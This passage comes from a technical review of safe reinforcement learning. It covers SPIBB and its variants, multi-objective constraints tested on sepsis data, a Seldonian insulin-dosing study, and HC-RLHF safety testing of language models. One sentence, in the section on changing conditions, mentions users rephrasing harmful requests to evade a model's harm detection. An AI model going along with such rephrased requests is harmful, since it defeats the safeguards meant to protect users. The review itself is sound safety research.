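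Both versions of SPIBB came close to the best policy on large data sets. With N_min = 20, they also stayed safe in the worst 1% of runs. HCPI was nearly safe, but its average return was well short of the best. The robust MDP did worse than a policy optimized directly on the estimated model. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where the data were plentiful, instead of going to the goal, because the states around the goal were uncertain.

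These results are better evidence of performance than of guarantees. Laroche and colleagues tried several values of δ for HCPI and chose 0.9, which permits a 90% chance of returning a policy worse than the baseline. They also scored eleven blends of a learned policy and the baseline on the test data and returned the one with the highest lower bound, whereas Thomas tests a single candidate to keep the error rate at δ. They ran the robust MDP without its safety test, which would have returned the baseline for every data set under 50,000 episodes, and ran SPIBB with thresholds far too low for its theorem to be informative.

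SPIBB's advantage also depends on how good the baseline is. In a second experiment, on randomly generated MDPs, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst 1% of runs when the baseline was close to optimal. Laroche and colleagues count a small loss as safe here because their theorem allows one. When the baseline was poor, SPIBB was too cautious on small data sets, and the algorithm that treated the model as accurate had a higher average return and was safer.

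Laroche and colleagues also adapted SPIBB to a neural network that steers a simulated helicopter. Because the states are continuous, the same state rarely occurs twice, so they replaced the counts with a measure of how many similar situations the data contain. The network's average score was well below the baseline's without SPIBB and higher than the baseline's with it. For thresholds of 8 or more, the average over the worst 10% of runs was also higher than the baseline's. The theorem does not extend to this version.

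### Partial fallback and NSF

Suppose a hospital's records cover common conditions well and a few rare ones badly. SPIBB can improve treatment for the common conditions while leaving the hospital's practice for the rare ones unchanged. A Seldonian algorithm tests the candidate policy as a whole, so if the candidate also changes treatment for the rare conditions, the resulting uncertainty can make it fail the test. The hospital then loses the well-supported improvements too.

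The Seldonian definition does not require this loss. As with a Lagrangian method, a designer could use SPIBB to choose the candidate and then apply the usual safety test to it. The test would add protection that SPIBB lacks, because SPIBB's guarantee relies on the MDP describing the problem correctly, with states that contain everything relevant to what happens next. If doctors chose treatments using information missing from the records, a high count for a state–action pair would not make its estimate reliable. Importance sampling does not need an MDP model, but it does need the probabilities with which the doctors chose each treatment.

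Importance sampling works poorly for long episodes. Laroche and colleagues cite a 2017 result, which Thomas co-authored, that the amount of data it needs for safe improvement can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For a fixed V_max, the loss in SPIBB's theorem grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), a common measure of how far ahead a policy has to plan.

SPIBB also needs the baseline policy itself in order to copy it. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves that an estimate can be enough if the user has only records of the policy's decisions.

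### More than one kind of harm

Thomas and colleagues regard earlier methods that guarantee improvement with high probability as Seldonian or quasi-Seldonian, but limited to one definition of undesirable behaviour, a fall in the main objective. A guarantee of improvement would not rule out a policy that raises the expected return but causes more harm, which can happen in insulin dosing.

*Multi-Objective SPIBB*, by Thomas, Laroche, Harsh Satija and Joelle Pineau, removes this restriction. The user supplies several reward signals, some of which can penalise particular harms, and a weight for each. The algorithm maximises the weighted sum, but with probability above 1 − δ the new policy must do at least as well as the baseline on each signal, up to a small tolerance. A badly chosen weight can then make the policy less useful without making any of the harms much worse than under the baseline.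 The method assumes that one known baseline produced all the data.

Satija and colleagues give two algorithms. S-OPT builds on a softer form of SPIBB, which replaces the threshold with a budget. In each state s, the new policy π must satisfy

Σ_a e(s, a) |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε,

where e(s, a) measures the uncertainty about a pair. With ε = 0.1, the probability of an action whose error is 1 can change by at most 0.1. S-OPT also requires that, in every state, the new policy's actions look at least as good as the baseline's for each signal, according to the estimated model.

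H-OPT extends Thomas's approach. It uses importance sampling to estimate each signal, and a candidate passes only if the lower bound for every signal is at least the baseline's observed average. It divides δ equally among these bounds. H-OPT does not need a finite MDP, but its estimates vary more and its search is harder.

Satija and colleagues tested S-OPT and H-OPT on 100 random grids, with a reward for reaching a goal and a penalty for stepping into pits. At δ = 0.1, both kept the violation rate below 10% for all data set sizes. An algorithm that maximised only the weighted sum had a high violation rate even with the most data. S-OPT improved more than H-OPT on the same data after the researchers tuned ε on a single grid before running the rest.

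They also used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. One signal was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not, and the other penalised treatments that doctors had chosen fewer than ten times in the same state. The table shows estimated results when the user gives all the weight to survival.

| Policy | Survival return (higher is better) | Rare-treatment penalty (lower is better) |
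|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Weighted sum only | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| S-OPT | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| H-OPT | 66.0 | 13.4 |

Maximising survival alone doubled the penalty for rare treatments, and its apparent gain in survival relies partly on treatments for which there is little data. S-OPT and H-OPT prevented the increase in the penalty but improved survival very little. H-OPT probably changed nothing, since it has exactly the same scores under another choice of weights, and its survival return equals one that Satija and colleagues report for the clinicians on test data.

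With equal weights on both signals, S-OPT's estimated survival return rose to 86.8 and its penalty fell to 2.5. The weighted sum alone did about as well, so most of the improvement here came from the weights. These figures are off-policy estimates, and Satija and colleagues warn that the policies are not ready for hospitals.

Both algorithms protect each signal relative to the baseline, so if the baseline already causes too much harm, the new policy may too. Satija and colleagues explain how to impose a fixed limit instead, as in a CMDP. The algorithm adds the estimated improvement to the baseline's return and subtracts an allowance for error. If the result does not reach the limit, the algorithm returns NSF.

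### A flaw in the soft version's proof

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), by Kimia Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, introduces the softer form of SPIBB. The paper's safety proof assumes that uncertainty does not grow much from one step to the next, meaning that the expected error at the next state–action pair is less than 1/γ times the error at the current one. Scholl and colleagues show that this assumption can fail in a very simple MDP.

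Scholl and colleagues' counterexample has a starting state with one action, which leads with equal probability to one of n end states, so the end states split the starting state's visits. Because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, the average error at the end states is at least √n times the error at the start. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of about 1.05, but two end states produce a factor of at least 1.41. Scholl and colleagues also checked the random MDPs that Nadjahi and her co-authors had used and, for discount factors above 0.6, found no baseline and data set that satisfied the assumption everywhere.

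Their repaired algorithm also requires the new policy's actions to look at least as good as the baseline's in every state, based on the average return that followed each action in the data. The proof requires those returns to be independent. On the boat problem, with the loss limited to 8 below the baseline's 29.5, the worst 1% of runs averaged 32.1 after a million steps of data. A bound that uses the variance of the returns raised this to 35.4, compared with 43.1 for the best possible policy. The guarantee held in all 10,000 runs, although the settings allowed it to fail in 1% of them, which suggests that the bounds are still too conservative.

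S-OPT already includes a requirement of this kind, so it does not need the assumption that failed. But it judges actions from the estimated model. Scholl and colleagues switched to observed returns because they did not know how to apply Hoeffding's inequality to a model's estimates. They do not discuss S-OPT, so their correction does not show whether S-OPT's proof needs the same change.

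## Does the guarantee hold in experiments, and what does it cost?

A safety test is useful only if good policies can pass it with the amount of data users have. Thomas and colleagues examined this in a simulation of insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. People with this disease inject insulin before meals to stop their blood sugar from rising too far. High blood sugar damages the body over time, but too much insulin can make blood sugar fall so low that the person becomes confused, falls into a coma or dies.

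### Insulin dosing

A program called a bolus calculator recommends each dose, using two settings that differ from person to person, the carbohydrate ratio (CR) and the correction factor (CF):

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + (carbohydrate in the meal) / CR.

With CR = 10 and CF = 12.5, someone who is 50 mg/dL above target and about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate should inject 4 + 6 = 10 units. Lowering either setting increases the dose.

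The patient was a simulated adult in T1DMS, a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for pre-clinical animal trials. Each episode was one day with three meals of random size at random times. Thomas and colleagues assumed that a physician had chosen a range for each setting, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. These ranges included nearly optimal settings, with CR around 10, and dangerous ones, with CR around 8.5. The existing policy picked a random pair of settings from this region each day. The algorithm could replace it with any of 27 candidates, each of which picked from a quarter of the region.

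The objective penalised deviations from the target and counted those below it twice as heavily as those above. Under the behavioural constraint, a candidate was unacceptable if it increased the penalty for low blood sugar relative to the existing policy, with δ set to 0.05. The algorithm was quasi-Seldonian and computed its bounds with Student's t-test. It needed 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the existing policy, so each had an error rate of 0.05/28, about 0.0018.

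Thomas and colleagues compared the Seldonian algorithm with one that estimated the return of the same 27 candidates in the same way and chose the one with the highest estimate, without a safety test. They ran both algorithms 200 times. The comparison algorithm always returned a new policy, and with little data that policy often increased low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that did. It found its first improvements with about one month of data, and with five months it returned a new policy every time.

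Zero failures in 200 trials puts the true failure rate below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. On small data sets, the algorithm avoided failures partly because it often returned "No Solution Found" (NSF). With five months of data, it returned a policy in every trial, so the same bound applies to the returned policies.

The test caused little delay, because the Seldonian algorithm began to return policies frequently at roughly 75 days of data, which is also when the comparison algorithm's failure rate fell to about 5%. A larger penalty for low blood sugar would not have fixed the comparison algorithm's early failures, because with little data it sometimes chose policies that were worse even by its own objective.

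### Other constraints and other patients

Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment with different constraints, running 32 trials for each. When they limited the time spent with high blood sugar, each of the 27 candidates either broke the constraint or lowered the main objective, and the algorithm returned NSF in every trial. The comparison algorithm increased high blood sugar even with a full year of data.

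They also tested all ten adults in the simulator without adapting the physician's range, which suited some of them badly. The Seldonian algorithm's observed failure rate stayed well below 5% for every patient and constraint. But with only 32 trials, even a patient with no failures could have a true failure rate of up to 9%.

These experiments show that the safety test prevented harm that the same method caused without it. Thomas and colleagues did not run a constrained MDP (CMDP) solver or baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), so the experiments do not show that the Seldonian algorithm is safer or needs less data than either. The algorithm had only two settings to tune and 27 candidates to choose from, so the experiments also do not show how well it would search a large space of policies.

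The 2019 paper compares Seldonian algorithms with other constrained methods in classification. The task was to predict from entrance exams whether students would earn a grade average above 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one definition, and on small data sets they often violated even those they were designed to enforce. The Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five over 250 trials, but with little data their classifiers were sometimes less accurate, or they returned no classifier.

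### Language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, which Thomas co-authored, provides a closer comparison with a CMDP method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from a language model, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to score well on those predictions. The CMDP method, Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2023), uses separate models for helpfulness and harm. It uses a Lagrange multiplier, adjusted during training, to maximise the average helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score, or cost, at or below a limit.

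The high-confidence version, HC-RLHF, makes two changes. During training it applies a stricter constraint,

average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ,

where τ is the user's limit and K depends on δ and the amount of data. It then applies the usual safety test, using a t-test bound on the average cost of the model's responses to held-out prompts. This avoids off-policy evaluation, because a developer can safely generate responses that no user will see.

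The experiments used three small open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. The table shows how an OpenAI model judged two of these models' responses to 100 unseen prompts.

| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
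| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The gains in helpfulness are unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for gains in harmlessness is weaker, because two equally harmless models would produce gaps at least this large about 6% of the time for Llama and 10% for Qwen. All the gains must come from differences in training, since the safety test only accepts or rejects a finished model.

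To check the guarantee, the researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 examples, with δ = 0.1 and τ = 0. None of the 30 models exceeded the limit on a large held-out data set, which puts the true failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the permitted 10%. But all 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the experiment provides no example of the test rejecting an unsafe model.

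Another experiment trained Llama 3.2-3B on 72,000 examples under five progressively stricter limits. HC-RLHF held out another 4,000 examples for its safety test. It met all five limits, while Safe RLHF met the three loosest (0, −4 and −7) and missed the two strictest (−9 and −12). With only one run per limit, the experiment can't show how often Safe RLHF misses its target.

### What a learned measure of harm leaves out

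HC-RLHF guarantees a limit on the average score from the cost model, not on harm itself. If the cost model doesn't detect a kind of harm, testing on more prompts won't reveal it.

HC-RLHF's limit of τ = 0 also need not mark the boundary between harmless and harmful responses. The cost model learns from pairs of responses in which people marked the more harmful one, and its training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the loss unchanged but could turn a pass into a failure. Safe RLHF adds terms to the loss that push scores up for harmful responses and down for harmless ones, but HC-RLHF drops these terms. The unclear meaning of 0 weakens one of the main advantages that Thomas and colleagues claim for behavioural constraints, that users can set limits in units they understand.

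An average can also hide rare, severe harms. If a model's responses score −10 in 99 cases out of 100 and +900 in the other, the average is −0.9, which meets a limit of 0. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the whole distribution of costs with that of the starting model. Its method, RAD, can give extra weight to the worst outcomes. On Qwen2.5-3B, the cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. Five of the seven versions of RAD did better (94% to 97%) and two did worse (92% and 88%).

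Yaswanth Chittepu was also a lead author of HC-RLHF, but RAD does not include HC-RLHF's safety test, and the experiments do not compare the two methods. A Seldonian algorithm could control rare harms if g were defined differently, for example as the share of responses whose cost exceeds a high threshold minus the largest acceptable share.

Another follow-up, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It uses a small set of prompts to choose a penalty weight λ for harm. The system can then generate several responses to each prompt and pick the one whose helpfulness score minus λ times its harm score is highest. This takes much less computation than retraining, but the constraint is again a soft limit on the average harm score, without a test that returns NSF. Thomas is not an author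 of either follow-up.

### How much data the test needs

A calculation from the insulin experiment's figures shows why Thomas and colleagues settled for approximate bounds. Under the existing policy, the patient had low blood sugar 1.02% of the time. Suppose the constraint is on this percentage and a candidate eliminates low blood sugar completely. Confirming the improvement with Hoeffding's inequality and the same 28 bounds would still take about 274,000 days of data, or 750 years, because the bound must allow for rare days spent entirely with low blood sugar. With the empirical Bernstein inequality, an exact bound that also uses the variance of the data, it would take at least 22 years.

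The t-test reduces this to months, and the insulin results suggest that its approximation was good enough for these simulated patients. They are weaker evidence about very rare harms, for which the t-test can be too lenient.

The data also have to include different CR and CF settings. If the patient had used the same settings every day, the algorithm could not have evaluated any others. Someone therefore has to try different settings before the algorithm can help, and the safety test does not cover any harm this causes.

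Test data are much easier to obtain for language models. With 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, the t-test's margin is about 2% of the cost's standard deviation, so the quality of the cost model matters far more than the number of prompts.

### Long episodes

A simple example shows why importance sampling works so poorly for long episodes. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the candidate policy always takes one particular action in each state. After 20 decisions, only about one episode in a million matches the candidate's actions. That episode gets a weight of about a million, and all the others get zero.

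The insulin algorithm avoids this problem because each policy picks its settings once a day, so each episode involves only one ratio. The ratio is 4 if the day's settings fall in the candidate's region and 0 if they do not. After a correction for the size of the region, the basic estimate is the average over the days whose settings fall inside it, about 25 in every 100. Thomas and colleagues reduced the noise further with predictions from an approximate model of the patient. Without these predictions, the algorithm failed more often, but still in well under 5% of trials.

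This solution suits problems with a few settings to tune. A policy that makes many random choices in each episode still needs a ratio for each choice. *Conformal Policy Control* limits the problem by capping the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and those of a safe existing policy. It uses data from the safe policy to decide how high the cap can be. A low cap makes the estimates more reliable but keeps the new policy close to the safe one.

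### Changing conditions and repeated runs

Changing conditions can weaken any of these guarantees. The HC-RLHF paper gives the example of users who rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020), by Yash Chandak, Thomas and others, presents an algorithm for conditions that change over time. The algorithm estimates how a candidate policy would have performed at different times in the past, extrapolates the trend and applies the safety test to the forecast. This works only if conditions change smoothly, so a sudden change could still make a returned policy unsafe.

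Error probabilities also add up over repeated runs, but dividing δ among the runs corrects for this without requiring much more data. If a clinic ran the insulin algorithm every month for a year and divided δ by 12, each run would need about 1.5 times as much data for the same margin of error, because the 28 bounds are already strict.

Language model developers face the same problem when they adjust the training and test again after an NSF. They also need fresh test prompts each time, because the earlier result can influence the new candidate. *Conformal Policy Control* extends its guarantee over several rounds of data collection, but it controls the expected loss. It does not separately limit how often an unlucky data set leads to a policy with too high a loss.

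### Fallbacks and undefined harms

In the insulin experiment, the constraint only prohibited making low blood sugar worse, so the existing treatment was an acceptable fallback by definition. If the algorithm returns NSF, the patient stays on that treatment even if it is dangerous.

If the limit is fixed, the fallback may itself break the constraint. The HC-RLHF paper suggests that a developer might return to the base model after an NSF. But in the RAD experiments, the cost model rated only 55% of the starting model's responses as safe. A developer with such a model would have to withhold it for NSF to be safe.

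Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not address harms the user never considered. Their insulin results show that a known harm can also increase if the user leaves it out of the constraints. The algorithm reduced low blood sugar but increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar. The user could add a constraint on high blood sugar, but for this patient, the algorithm had returned "No Solution Found" (NSF) in every trial with that constraint.
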